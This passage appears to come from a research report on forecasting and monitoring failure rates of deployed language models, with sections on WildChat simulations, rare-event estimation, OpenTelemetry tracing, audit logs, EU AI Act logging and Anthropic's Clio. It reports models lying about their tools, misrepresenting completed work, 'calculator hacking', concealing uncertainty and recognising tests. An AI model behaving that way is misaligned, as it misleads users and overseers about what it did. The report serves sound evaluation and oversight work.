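3. Have the model under test write a new reply.
4. Have a judge model grade the new reply against a fixed definition of each failure.
5. Count. If 24 of 200,000 new replies help with a non-violent crime, the forecast is 12 per 100,000.

After release, the developer runs the same grading on the new model's real traffic and compares the two rates.

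Using real conversations also makes it harder for a model to notice that it is being tested. OpenAI's research summary *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 classified 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests. The figure for conventional test suites was close to 100%.

The main trial forecast how often GPT-5.4 would fail in 20 ways, using conversations from the deployment of GPT-5.2. These are five of the results, per 100,000 replies:

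| Failure | GPT-5.2, measured | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Across 60 forecasts for three models, the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, and forecast and measured rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. The researchers also compared simulation with OpenAI's usual test, a set of prompts on which earlier models had misbehaved. In the 13 cases where both methods applied and the real rate changed at least 1.5-fold, simulation correctly predicted the direction of change 12 times and the usual test 7 times.

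A simpler forecast, which assumes that the new model will fail exactly as often as the last one, did better. For GPT-5.4, simulation was more accurate than this forecast in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was no better. Simulation was closer in 8 of the 11 categories where the failure rate changed at least 1.5-fold, and in only 3 of the other 9. The result for the 11 categories somewhat overstates simulation's advantage, because looking only at rates that changed puts a forecast of no change at a disadvantage, and nobody knows beforehand which rates will change.

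The researchers registered a first set of forecasts in March 2026, before GPT-5.4's release, and a second set in April, after the release but before they had looked at the results. After looking, they found that they had entered GPT-5.2's rate for fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7. With the correct rate, simulation did slightly worse than the no-change forecast instead of slightly better.

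The largest forecasting error was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. Its real rate was 21 times the forecast. To find the source of such errors, the researchers had GPT-5.4 write new replies to conversations from its own deployment. The inputs then matched, so any remaining error came from differences between the test software and the live product. Those differences caused most of the largest errors. Without them, the worst error would have been about 2.5-fold. This result is encouraging for public datasets, whose obvious weakness is their mix of inputs. However, GPT-5.2's conversations were only months old, while WildChat's are two to three years old.

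### The check against production traffic

*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) describes OpenAI's test of WildChat. The researchers drew about 100,000 WildChat conversations at random and had five OpenAI models (o3, GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4) each write a new final reply. GPT-5 graded the replies for 11 kinds of disallowed content and 8 kinds of misalignment, such as lying about tools. The researchers compared the failure rates with estimates from production traffic, based on roughly 200,000 or more conversations per model.

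By the rule of three, a failure has to occur in about 3 of every 100,000 replies to have a 95% chance of appearing at least once in a sample of 100,000.

Ninety-five percent of the WildChat predictions were within a factor of 11 (1.04 orders of magnitude) of the production rate. If the WildChat prediction is 10 per 100,000, the production rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.9 to 110 per 100,000.

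The correlation between WildChat rates and production rates was 0.65. If the researchers calculated it on logarithms, as is usual for rates that span four orders of magnitude, WildChat accounts for about 42% of the variation in production rates (0.65 squared). The forecasts from private traffic account for 83% (a correlation of 0.91), although they cover a different set of models. Much of either correlation comes from the easy task of telling common failures apart from rare ones.

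Ranking models within one category is harder. For each category, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* ranked the models by production rate and again by WildChat rate, and measured the agreement with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. The mean over 18 categories was 0.57. With five models, swapping the first and third and leaving the others in place, for example, gives a correlation of 0.6. WildChat is therefore informative about which model is worse, but an evaluator shouldn't rely on it for a single pair. When the paper used WildChat to pick the better of two GPT-5-series models, it was right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

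Calculator hacking, a failure that first appeared with GPT-5.1, could not have occurred in the older WildChat conversations. GPT-5.1 still showed it on inputs from those conversations, at about the same rate as in production.

WildChat did much worse on six failures that Sheahan and Carroll connect with agentic work, in which a model uses tools to carry out a task in many steps: misrepresenting completed work, promising background tasks, fabricating facts, lying about tools, calculator hacking and concealing uncertainty. About two thirds of the sampled WildChat conversations had no more than two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting. An agent's session may involve hundreds of tool calls whose results depend on the state of files and websites at that moment. For its own coding agents, OpenAI used a second model to simulate the tools, and gave it the original session, the code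 as it stood at the time and a database of past tool results. Another model, asked to pick the real session from a pair, chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Without those records, which public chat collections lack, the figure was 11.6%.

### Several averages for one error

OpenAI's publications give several figures for the average error of WildChat predictions. The error is the larger of the predicted and actual rates divided by the smaller. The figures differ because they cover different models and failures.

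| Average error | Inputs | Models | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.75× | Recent private traffic | GPT-5.1, 5.2, 5.4 | All tracked |
| 2.44× | WildChat | GPT-5.1, 5.2, 5.4 | All tracked |
| "Roughly 3×" | WildChat | GPT-5.1, 5.2, 5.4 | All tracked, as a rounded upper limit |
| 2.5× (3.1× without reasoning) | WildChat | GPT-5.1, 5.2, 5.4 | Misalignment only |
| 3.6× (4.0× without reasoning) | WildChat | Apparently all five | Misalignment only |

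"Without reasoning" means the judge could not see the model's chain of thought, the text in which it works towards an answer. Outside evaluators normally can't see it either. Without it, the error rose modestly on average but roughly tripled for concealed uncertainty.

Sheahan and Carroll also write that "raw" errors, a term they don't define, were about 37 times larger in the six agentic categories than in the rest. This figure can't be based on the same kind of average as the 3.6. The six make up most of the eight misalignment categories, and an error factor is never below 1, so an ordinary average for the eight would have to be at least 28. A few enormous misses could explain the difference. For example, if 29 predictions are off by a factor of 3 and one by a factor of 1,500, the ordinary mean of the 30 factors is 53, while the geometric mean, which averages their logarithms, is 3.7. A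 second measure that allows for small counts also showed a significant difference, so the agentic predictions are clearly worse, but the 37 is a poor guide to how far off a typical one is.

### How close is close enough

With an error of up to a factor of three in either direction, a WildChat rate of 10 per 100,000 could correspond to a true rate from 3.3 to 30. This is accurate enough to sort failures by how common they are. Two such estimates can appear in the wrong order only if the true rates differ by less than a factor of nine, so an evaluator could safely conclude that a failure at 300 per 100,000 is more common than one at 10.

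Estimates from public chats aren't accurate enough to check whether a model stays within a limit. Suppose a company promised that its model would give hateful replies no more than 10 times per 100,000, and an auditor measured 5 on WildChat. The average error is roughly a factor of three, so the true rate could be 15. With the factor of 11 that covers 95% of predictions, it could be 55.

Changes between model versions are usually smaller than the error in estimates from public chats. From GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, eight of nine disallowed-content rates changed by a factor of 2.2 or less. Comparisons between models can still work, because an error that affects both models equally cancels out. If WildChat's users provoke half as many hateful replies as ChatGPT's users do, whatever the model, the ratio between two models' rates stays correct. This is probably why the rankings are more accurate than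 chance even though the rates are rough.

Some of the error is due to chance. In production, GPT-5.4 gave unsafe replies about self-harm at a rate of 3.7 per 100,000. Samples of 100,000 conversations that perfectly represented production traffic would contain about four such replies on average, but any one sample could easily contain two or six. OpenAI could reduce this part of the error with a larger run, since WildChat has ten times as many conversations as OpenAI used.

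A symmetric error factor also treats a rate that is three times too low the same as one that is three times too high. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) observes that underestimates can miss real failures, while overestimates cause false alarms or misdirect auditors. For release decisions, an underestimate is usually worse. A developer could publish the ratio of the production rate to the WildChat rate for each failure. Outsiders could then correct their own estimates, at least until usage changed.

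### OpenAI's data and OpenAI's judge

An outsider with enough computing budget can repeat the WildChat half of the experiment, and because those conversations are public, anyone can trace a graded reply back to the conversation that prompted it. For the production half, outsiders have to trust the results OpenAI reports. OpenAI was also the only company to run the comparison, and it tested five models, all its own. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* acknowledges that WildChat may predict OpenAI's models especially well, because it consists of conversations with older OpenAI models, and recommends that other laboratories run the same test on their own models.

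The same judge graded both halves of the comparison, which can make them look more alike than they are. Suppose the true rate of some failure is 1 per 100,000 on WildChat and 10 per 100,000 in production, and the judge wrongly flags another 50 per 100,000 in both. The measured rates would be 51 and 60, so a tenfold difference would look like an 18% difference, and WildChat would appear to be an excellent proxy. OpenAI answers that it had already validated its graders for earlier safety reports, and it describes all its rates as the output of a fixed grading procedure that may be imperfect. That description is fair, but it doesn't show how much of the agreement comes from mistakes the judge made on both halves.

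The judge's origin matters more when the models come from competing companies. In a separate test, Sheahan and Carroll gave 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four companies and asked GPT-5.4 whether each reply contained anything it considered misaligned. They concede that the judge may be "marking its own homework" by favouring OpenAI's models. To check this, they repeated the grading with o3, which reversed the order of only 5 of the 105 pairs of models. But o3 is also an OpenAI model and could have the same bias, so a judge from another company would have been a stronger test.

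Better support comes from Petri, a tool from Anthropic that stages invented conversations to provoke serious misbehaviour. For the 11 models that both methods covered, the WildChat and Petri rankings had a correlation of 0.97. Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations but don't know which is right. WildChat may pick up a general tendency that also shows in high-stakes situations, or Petri's overall score may largely reflect ordinary failures such as invented facts. Either way, the match is evidence about how the models rank, not about how often any of them fails.

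### Many inputs or many replies

All these tests used one reply per conversation. A chatbot normally chooses its words partly at random, so the same input can produce thousands of harmless replies and then a harmful one. Let q be the probability that the reply to a given input is harmful. The rate of harmful replies in deployment is the average of q over all the inputs users send. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) distinguishes deployment risk, which averages over inputs, from the narrower problem of rare replies to one fixed input.

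If an evaluator draws n inputs at random and generates m replies to each, the variance of the estimated rate is

Var = (1/n) × [ Var(q) + (average of q(1 − q)) / m ]

Generating more replies to each input shrinks only the second term. Suppose 1 input in 1,000 is risky, with a 10% chance of a harmful reply, and the others are safe. The overall rate is 1 in 10,000. One reply to each of 100,000 inputs gives a standard error of 0.3 in 10,000. A hundred replies to each of 1,000 inputs is the same number of replies but gives a standard error of 1.0 in 10,000, because 37% of such samples contain no risky input. The design effect is 10.9, the same as for the 100 heavy users who each contributed 100 messages.

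Repeated replies are instead the right way to test whether a model that refuses a dangerous request will always refuse it. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave 313 harmful requests to five small open models. Llama-3.1-8B's single most likely reply was harmful for 1.6% of the requests. When the model generated 10,000 random replies to each request, at least one was harmful for 74% of them.

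Ten thousand replies per request is expensive, so Angell and colleagues use *importance sampling*. They build an unsafe version of the model by adding a fixed vector to its internal activations, draw replies from that version, and weight each harmful reply by

probability under the real model / probability under the unsafe version

The weights correct for the oversampling, as Pinterest's do. If 200 of 500 replies are harmful and their average weight is 0.001, the estimate is 0.4 × 0.001, or 4 in 10,000. At that rate, 500 replies from the real model would probably include no harmful ones. On the harmful requests and on tests of flattery and invented facts, the method matched brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer replies.

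Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, estimate how often a safety-trained model fails when failures are rare. They compare the model before and after safety training, which lowered the probability of certain words, and reverse that change step by step, past the original model, until the failure is common. In one coding task, 124 of 1,024 replies then failed. They use the word probabilities in those failures to calculate how fast the failure rate falls with each step back toward the trained model, then extrapolate to the trained model's rate. If the natural logarithm of the rate falls by 1.7 per step (an invented figure), 5.5 steps reduce the rate from 12% to about 1 in 100,000. Of 41 such estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of a direct count, which can take hundreds of thousands of replies.

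Both methods are less reliable when the altered model fails in different ways from the real one. In one task, none of the real model's failing programs appeared among the altered model's failures. Importance sampling then gave an estimate of about 1% of the true rate, while the extended line was only 31% too high. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) avoids altered models by sampling only from the original and repeatedly shifting effort towards half-written replies that seem likely to end in the failure.

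None of these methods shows which inputs people send, and q can vary enormously between inputs that mean the same thing. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each request 25 times. For a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's estimated chance of giving a harmful answer was about 1 in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst rewording. They conclude that an estimate for a single query is a poor proxy for behaviour in deployment. They could predict the worst case among unseen requests from a sample of other requests, but both sets came from the same pool of reworded benchmark questions. WildChat or a company's logs would be a more realistic pool.

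An evaluator who knew q exactly would still need to collect many inputs. In the example above, knowing q exactly for 10,000 random inputs gives the same precision as sampling one reply to each of 100,000. Outsiders would also struggle to estimate q. Angell and colleagues need the model's weights, Reichherzer and colleagues need the word probabilities of two versions of the model, and Liu and colleagues use its internal representations. Only OpenAI has all of these for ChatGPT.

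For rare events, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* proposes combining the two approaches by oversampling the conversations most likely to provoke a failure and then correcting with weights. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of 1 million. Oversampling would raise that chance if some past conversation can provoke the failure. There may be no such conversation if a new model fails only when it uses an ability that its predecessors lacked.

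## Recording one AI call so that it can be traced

OpenAI could simulate its coding agents convincingly only because it had stored the tool outputs from the original sessions. Many companies record this kind of data with OpenTelemetry, an open standard for describing what software did and when. Its generative AI conventions specify what to record about each language model call, so engineers can search records from different products in the same way.

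The conventions are unfinished. The monitoring company Datadog (2026) reported that the conventions moved to their own repository in June 2026, where they can change without waiting for the rest of the standard. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reports that the new repository labelled them "Development" and had no official release as of 21 August. The field names below follow OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* as of April 2026, before the move, and some may change.

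### One request in five spans

OpenTelemetry's basic record is the *span*, which describes one operation and its start and end times. Each span has its own identifier of 16 hexadecimal digits. All the spans of one request share a 32-digit *trace identifier*, and together they form a *trace*. Every span except the first stores the identifier of its *parent*, the span of the operation that started it.

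Suppose that on 20 November 2026 a customer asks an online shop's assistant, "Can I still return the kettle from order 55120?" The assistant replies, "Sorry, the 14-day return period for your kettle ended on 14 November." In fact the shop allows 30 days, so the customer has until 30 November. The request produces five spans, with letters here in place of their identifiers:

| Span | Parent | What happened | What the span can store |
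|---|---|---|---|
| A, invoke_agent | None | The assistant took the question and worked until it had an answer | Agent name, conversation identifier |
| B, retrieval | A | It searched the shop's help pages | Name of the document store; if enabled, the query and each document's identifier and relevance score |
| C, chat | A | The model read the question and a help page, and asked for the delivery date | Models, response identifier, token counts; if enabled, the messages |
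| D, execute_tool | A | The software looked up the order | Tool name, call identifier; if enabled, the arguments and result |
| E, chat | A | The model read the delivery date and wrote the answer | The same fields as C |

Span A follows a companion document, OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*. The database company Greptime (2026) points out that older tracing had spans for web requests and database queries but none for an agent's run.

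Here is the record for span E, the call that wrote the answer:

| Field | Value | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Trace identifier | 9f2c47d1e8b05a3664c1f07b2ad98e35 | Every span |
| Span identifier | 41c8e07d52ab93f6 | Every span |
| Parent span identifier | 7d20b6f48e13c95a | Every span but the first |
| Start and end | 10:14:07.3 to 10:14:08.9 UTC | Every span |
| gen_ai.operation.name | chat | Required |
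| gen_ai.provider.name | example-ai | Required |
| gen_ai.conversation.id | conv_8812 | If available |
| gen_ai.request.model | support-large | If available |
| gen_ai.response.model | support-large-2026-10-05 | Recommended |
| gen_ai.response.id | resp_60417 | Recommended |
| gen_ai.response.finish_reasons | stop | Recommended |
| gen_ai.usage.input_tokens | 640 | Recommended |
| gen_ai.usage.output_tokens | 18 | Recommended |
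| gen_ai.input.messages | The question, a passage from a help page, and the delivery date | Opt-in |
| gen_ai.output.messages | "Sorry, the 14-day return period for your kettle ended on 14 November." | Opt-in |

Tokens are the words and word fragments that a model reads and writes. The record has two model fields because developers often request a model by a general name, or alias, and the provider decides which version answers. In OpenTelemetry's example, a request for gpt-4 gets a reply from gpt-4-0613. The response identifier usually comes from the provider, so the shop can quote it when asking the provider about this reply.

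### From the wrong answer to its source

A reviewer who finds this answer in a sample of outputs can look up resp_60417 to find span E. The reviewer can then search for span E's trace identifier to retrieve all five spans.

Span D contains the order number and the result "delivered 31 October", which matches the shop's order database, so the lookup worked. The input messages in span E include a passage that gives customers 14 days, so the model repeated this rule rather than inventing it. Span B lists two documents, returns-2024 with a relevance score of 0.91 and returns-2026 with 0.88. The software passes only the higher-scoring document to the model. The shop replaced the 2024 page in March but left it in the search index.

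Deleting the old page fixes the fault. The reviewer can also find other customers who may have received the same wrong answer by searching for every trace in which returns-2024 came first.

The search worked because the old page still existed under its own identifier. OpenTelemetry specifies at least an identifier and a score for each retrieved document, but not a version. If the shop had kept one page and edited it, the identifier would now lead to the correct 30-day rule. The passage in span E would still show that the model had read "14 days", but without that passage the model would appear to have made the mistake itself.

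### What each field is for

The next table removes one field at a time from the five records and gives a question that becomes hard or impossible to answer.

| Field removed | Question |
|---|---|
| Trace identifier | Do these spans belong to one request, if a step between them is missing? |
| Span identifier | Are two matching records one event stored twice, or two events? |
| Parent span identifier | Which step started this search, if several ran at once? |
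| Start and end times | Which returns policy was in force? |
| Requested model | Did the shop ask for this model, or did the provider substitute it? |
| Answering model | Did the wrong answers begin with a new version? |
| Response identifier | Which entry in the provider's log is this reply? |
| Token counts | Was the input long enough to have included a help page, if nobody stored the text? |
| Retrieved documents | Which page supplied the 14-day rule, if several contain it? |
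| Tool arguments and result | Did the software look up the right order? |
| Input messages | Did the model read the 14-day rule or make it up? |
| Output messages | What did the assistant tell the customer? |

Some fields can partly replace each other. Spans B to E all have A as their parent, so a reviewer could reassemble this trace without its trace identifier. If the parent links were missing too, the reviewer would have only the times to go on. At 10 requests a second, each lasting two seconds, about 20 requests are in progress at any moment, and the reviewer could not tell which search belonged to which request.

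The fields in the last four rows are off by default. OpenTelemetry cites sensitive content, storage costs, regulation and the need to control who sees user data. With the default settings, a reviewer would see that the assistant searched, looked something up and wrote 18 tokens, with no sign of trouble. The field for document identifiers and scores is also off by default, although it normally contains nothing the customer wrote. A shop that won't store conversations could enable just that field, if its software allows it, and still trace a customer's complaint to returns-2024.

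For systems in production, OpenTelemetry recommends keeping the text in separate storage and putting a reference to it on the span. Engineers can then work with the traces while only a few people can open the conversations. The April text left a common format for these references to be defined later. It also recommends running the upload step even for requests whose traces will be discarded. The text store can therefore cover more of the target population than the trace store, but a reviewer who samples from the text store will draw some conversations that have no trace.

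### How ordinary practice breaks the trail

Software usually retries a failed model call. Suppose an assistant makes one model call per request, and 50 of 1,000 calls time out and then succeed on the second try. The log contains 1,050 calls and 50 errors, an error rate of 4.8%, although every customer got an answer. Some of the 50 may also have produced a complete reply that arrived too late, so the provider's log would contain replies that no customer saw. Counting requests by their first span avoids both problems. Monitoring software can also create duplicates by resending a batch of records after a network fault. A retried call has a new span identifier, but these copies have the same one as the original record, so a reviewer can safely delete them.

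An alias such as "support-large" hides changes of model. If the provider points it at a new version on 1 December, the requested-model field stays the same, and an analyst who has only that field will combine two models' error rates. The provider field can also mislead, because many services accept requests in OpenAI's format and forward them to other companies' models. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for OpenAI client operations* adds a "system fingerprint", a code that OpenAI can return to indicate changes in the setup behind a model.

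Version 1.37 of the conventions renamed the field gen_ai.system to gen_ai.provider.name, but OpenTelemetry specified that existing recording software should keep using the old names by default, to avoid breaking running systems. A search on the new name misses records that use the old one and returns no error. Groves (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI in the wild*, warns of such silent failures and adds that one layer of software that does not follow the standard can break an agent's whole trace.

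Records can also be lost on the way to storage. OpenTelemetry's *When Missing Telemetry Is the Signal* (2026) describes a system in which every service stays available and error rates stay low while one data transfer silently drops events. If the transfer mostly drops large records, long conversations will be missing from any later sample.

Finally, logs expire. If the shop deletes traces after 30 days, it may have no trace of the kettle answer by the time a customer disputes it in January. Traces, conversation text, old help pages and the provider's log often have different deletion dates, and an investigation can go no further than the first missing record.

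### Deciding which traces to keep

OpenTelemetry's *Sampling* argues that a team whose requests mostly succeed does not need every trace to understand its systems. Software can decide whether to keep a trace at the start of the request (*head sampling*) or after it has all or most of the trace's spans (*tail sampling*). The monitoring company Honeycomb explains that OpenTelemetry's head sampling never creates spans for a rejected request, so nobody can recover them later.

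Head sampling uses the trace identifier as a random number. Its last 14 digits encode a number R, from 0 up to just below 2⁵⁶, and the software keeps the trace if R is at least a threshold T. OpenTelemetry's *TraceState Handling* gives the formulas that connect T with the inclusion probability and the weight, which it calls the adjusted count:

probability = (2⁵⁶ − T) / 2⁵⁶

weight = 2⁵⁶ / (2⁵⁶ − T)

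To keep 1% of traces, T must be 99% of 2⁵⁶. In a worked example in Elastic's *How we fixed head-based sampling in OpenTelemetry*, this threshold is stored as "th:fd70a4" and each kept trace has a weight of 100. The last 14 digits of the kettle trace's ID, c1f07b2ad98e35, come to about 76% of 2⁵⁶. The shop would therefore keep this trace at a sampling rate of 25%, where the threshold is 75%, but not at 1%.

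Every service that handles the request receives the same trace identifier, so services with the same threshold all keep the trace or all drop it. OpenSearch's *Sampling Strategies* recommends that each service also follow the decision of the service that called it. Otherwise, one service might keep its part of a trace that another has dropped.

A head sampler can't favour failures because it decides before the call finishes. OpenTelemetry lists five fields that should be available when a model call begins: the operation, the provider, the requested model, and the server's address and port. A tail sampler can use errors, duration and everything else in the trace, but it has to hold each trace in memory until it decides. MLflow's *Sampling Strategies for Distributed Systems Observability* recommends combining a light head sample with tail rules that catch errors and slow requests, but it advises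 teams not to sample traces of language-model and agent calls at all.

That exception makes sense because "error" in these rules means a technical failure, such as a timeout. The kettle answer was wrong, but the model finished normally, so the span has no error code. A rule that keeps all errors and 1% of everything else would have had a 1% chance of keeping it.

Applied to a million requests, the same rule gives these expected results:

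| | Technical errors | Wrong answers | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests | 20,000 | 4,900 | 975,100 |
| Chance of keeping each | 100% | 1% | 1% |
| Traces kept | 20,000 | 49 | 9,751 |
| Share of kept traces | 67% | 0.16% | 33% |
| Weight | 1 | 100 | 100 |
| Weighted share | 2% | 0.49% | 97.5% |

An analyst who ignores the weights will overstate technical errors 34-fold and understate wrong answers threefold. The unweighted figure for technical errors also understates relative changes. If these errors doubled from 2% to 4% of requests, their share of the kept traces would rise only from 67% to 81%.

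Weighting the traces, as Pinterest does with its Pins, recovers the true rates on average, but the analyst needs each trace's inclusion probability. If the team raised the sampling rate from 1% to 5% halfway through the month, the current rule gives the wrong probability for earlier traces. OpenTelemetry's *TraceState* therefore requires head samplers that follow the specification to store the sampling threshold with each span they keep.

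The weights are easy to get wrong when head and tail sampling are combined. If a 10% head sample comes first, a tail sampler set to keep all errors keeps only the errors in that 10%, so each one has a weight of 10. If the tail sampler also independently draws 1% of the other requests in the head sample, each of those it keeps has a weight of 1,000. As a check, the weights of all kept traces should add up to roughly the number of requests the servers counted.

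### Showing that nobody changed the record

A *hash* is a short code that a program calculates from a piece of data. SHA-256, a common method, produces 64 hexadecimal digits. Changing one character of the data gives a very different code, and nobody has published a practical way to construct other data with the same code. If the shop hashes the kettle record on 20 November, a reviewer can repeat the calculation in January. A match shows that the record has not changed since the shop hashed it.

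However, an employee who can rewrite a record can usually also rewrite a hash stored beside it. An *append-only log*, to which people can add entries but in which they cannot change old ones, makes this harder. One way to make changes detectable is to include the previous entry's hash in each new one:

hₖ = H(hₖ₋₁, recordₖ)

H is the hash function and hₖ is the hash of entry k. Changing record 500 changes h₅₀₀ and every hash after it. The shop could still recalculate the whole chain, so it needs to give the latest hash to an outsider, such as an auditor, every evening. Any later change to that day's records or earlier ones would then produce a mismatch. A branching version called a Merkle tree lets the shop prove that one record belongs to a log of a million by supplying about 20 hashes instead of the full log.

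This also protects a random sample. If the auditor receives the latest hash before choosing the random numbers, the shop can't alter or remove awkward records after learning which ones the auditor has drawn.

The shop can delete personal data without breaking a hash chain if the chain contains only a hash of each conversation and the text is stored elsewhere. However, anyone can guess a short text such as "Yes.", hash it and look for a match. To prevent this, the shop can add a secret random value to each text before hashing, and delete that value when it deletes the text.

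None of this proves that a record was accurate or that the log is complete. A request that the software never recorded leaves no gap in the chain. The generative AI conventions have no field for a hash, so a team that wants one has to add its own.

### Why running the request again is not enough

A company that keeps only the input to save storage can seldom regenerate the same output later, because a model normally picks each token partly at random. If each token in the kettle answer had an 80% chance of being picked, the model would produce the same 18 tokens in only 0.8¹⁸, or about 2%, of attempts. At the same odds, it would practically never reproduce a 200-token answer.

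Developers can ask for less randomness or supply a *seed*, a number that fixes the starting point of the random choices. OpenTelemetry says only that a seed makes the same result "more likely". Even a model set to choose the most likely token every time can give different answers, because servers process many requests together, and the grouping can change the order of the arithmetic and therefore the rounding. A tiny difference can change which of two nearly equal tokens ranks first, and all the text after it may then differ. Over months, the provider may also retire the model version, and the shop may change its instructions or help pages.

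Rerunning is still useful for testing a cause. Suppose an engineer runs the kettle request 50 times with the 2024 page and 50 times with the 2026 page. The answer gives a 14-day limit 46 times with the old page and never with the new one. This is strong evidence that the old page caused the mistake, even if none of the 46 answers repeats the original wording. The engineer should supply the stored delivery date instead of calling the tool again, since the order may have changed. A second call to some other tools, such as one that issues refunds, could also do damage.

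### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, has logging rules for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. An assistant that answers questions about returns would normally fall outside this category.

| Article | Who must act | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider (the developer or seller) | Build the system so that it can record events automatically throughout its lifetime |
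| 19 | Provider | Keep the logs under its control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months |
| 26(6) | Deployer (the organisation using the system) | Keep the logs under its control for the same minimum period |

Other EU or national law, particularly data protection law, can change the six-month period. Banks and other financial institutions keep these logs with the records that financial services law already requires.

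Article 12 requires logs that help identify situations in which the system may pose a risk or has undergone a substantial modification, and that support monitoring by the provider and the deployer. The Act lists minimum contents only for logs of remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result.

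None of these duties applies yet. The rules for most stand-alone high-risk systems were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, delayed them. It entered into force on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those embedded in products. The delay was partly meant to give companies access to technical standards before the requirements apply, and those standards were still being developed.

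For most high-risk systems, the three articles leave open nearly every choice described above. They do not require a particular log format, trace identifiers, a field for the model version, hashes or append-only storage. They also do not specify whether a log must contain full inputs and outputs, and they contain no rules on sampling. Article 12 does require logs that help to identify risky situations. A log of only 1% of ordinary requests would miss about 99% of the risky situations that cause no technical error, although a provider could argue that it is enough for monitoring.

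The minimum period is short for tracing complaints. If six months counts as suitable for a hiring system, an applicant rejected in February 2028 who complains in September may find that the employer and the provider have both lawfully deleted the log.

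## How Anthropic's Clio summarises conversations without exposing them

Anthropic built Clio to let its researchers study millions of conversations without opening any, whereas a complete trace lets a reviewer open the conversation behind a single output. Claude reads the conversations, and the researchers see only descriptions of large groups of them and the size of each group. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024) describes the system, which Anthropic now calls Anthropic Insights.

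### From one conversation to a group

A research run has six steps:

1. **Draw.** Clio takes a random sample of conversations, often several hundred thousand or more.
2. **Extract.** A small Claude model answers set questions about each conversation, such as what the user is asking for. Its instructions are to use at most two sentences and to leave out names and other proper nouns. Ordinary software records simple facts, such as the number of messages.
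3. **Group.** Another model turns each answer into a list of 768 numbers, so that answers with similar meanings get similar numbers. An algorithm called *k-means* then sorts the answers into k groups. It starts with k centres, assigns each answer to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its answers, and repeats.
4. **Drop.** Clio discards groups with too few conversations or too few accounts.
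5. **Describe.** A larger Claude model reads 50 answers from the group and 50 similar ones from outside it, then writes a title and a two-sentence description.
6. **Check.** Claude scores each description for privacy from 1 (could identify a person) to 5 (entirely general), and Clio removes any that contain private details.

Clio also sorts the groups, of which there may be thousands, into a few dozen broad categories. Tamkin and colleagues estimated the cost at about $49 for 100,000 conversations. They illustrate the process with conversations from WildChat, including this one:

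| Stage | Text |
|---|---|
| Conversation | A player asks why their crew in the Roblox game Jailbreak would want ranked matches when the top crews are online |
| Extracted request | Reasons why a crew in the game Jailbreak might want ranked matches against top crews |
| Group | "Advise on competitive gaming strategies and rankings" |
| Broad category | "Create and analyze diverse media content and entertainment" |

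The extracted request still includes the game's name, although the instructions forbid proper nouns. The group's title omits the name, which shows why Anthropic relies on several layers of protection. The broad category no longer shows that the conversation was about a game.

### The test with known topics

To test Clio's accuracy, Tamkin and colleagues had Claude write 19,476 conversations on 20 topics in 15 languages. Clio summarised and grouped them without being given the topics. Claude then assigned each group to one of the 20, and 94% of the conversations ended up under the right topic, compared with 5% for random guessing. In a similar test on 18 harmful or unethical topics, the figure was 84%.

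The test shows that summarising and grouping usually preserve a conversation's broad topic across languages. It is less informative about rare topics, which false positives inflate most, as in Pinterest's estimates. If the 6% of conversations that were misclassified were spread evenly over 20 topics, each topic would wrongly gain 0.3% of all conversations. A topic with a true share of 5% would also lose about 0.3%, so its measured share would stay correct, but a topic with a true share of 0.1% would appear about four times as common as it is.

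Each invented conversation also had one intended topic. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) estimates that roughly 10% of real Claude.ai conversations cover several, and Clio puts each conversation in only one group. Staff checked the summaries of 100 randomly chosen real conversations and found 93 accurate (95% interval, 86% to 97%). Most errors came from long conversations on several topics, where the summary tended to keep the more harmful requests and omit others.

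These accuracy figures apply to topics. Anthropic warns against citing them for questions about Claude's behaviour or the user's emotions, which the original study did not test. If the question is what Claude did wrong, Claude will find a fault in every conversation unless "nothing notable" is an allowed answer. The instructions for naming groups also slightly favour titles that describe harm. Anthropic therefore recommends using fixed categories to measure prevalence and the open-ended groups to understand what each category contains. Two runs on the same data will produce different groups.

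### The privacy tests

In the original privacy audit, a Claude model graded text from 5,000 conversations at three stages. It counted details as private if they could identify a person, a small group or a specific organisation.

| Stage | Share with private details |
|---|---|
| Raw conversations | About 10% |
| Summaries of single conversations | About 1.5% |
| Descriptions of groups | None found |

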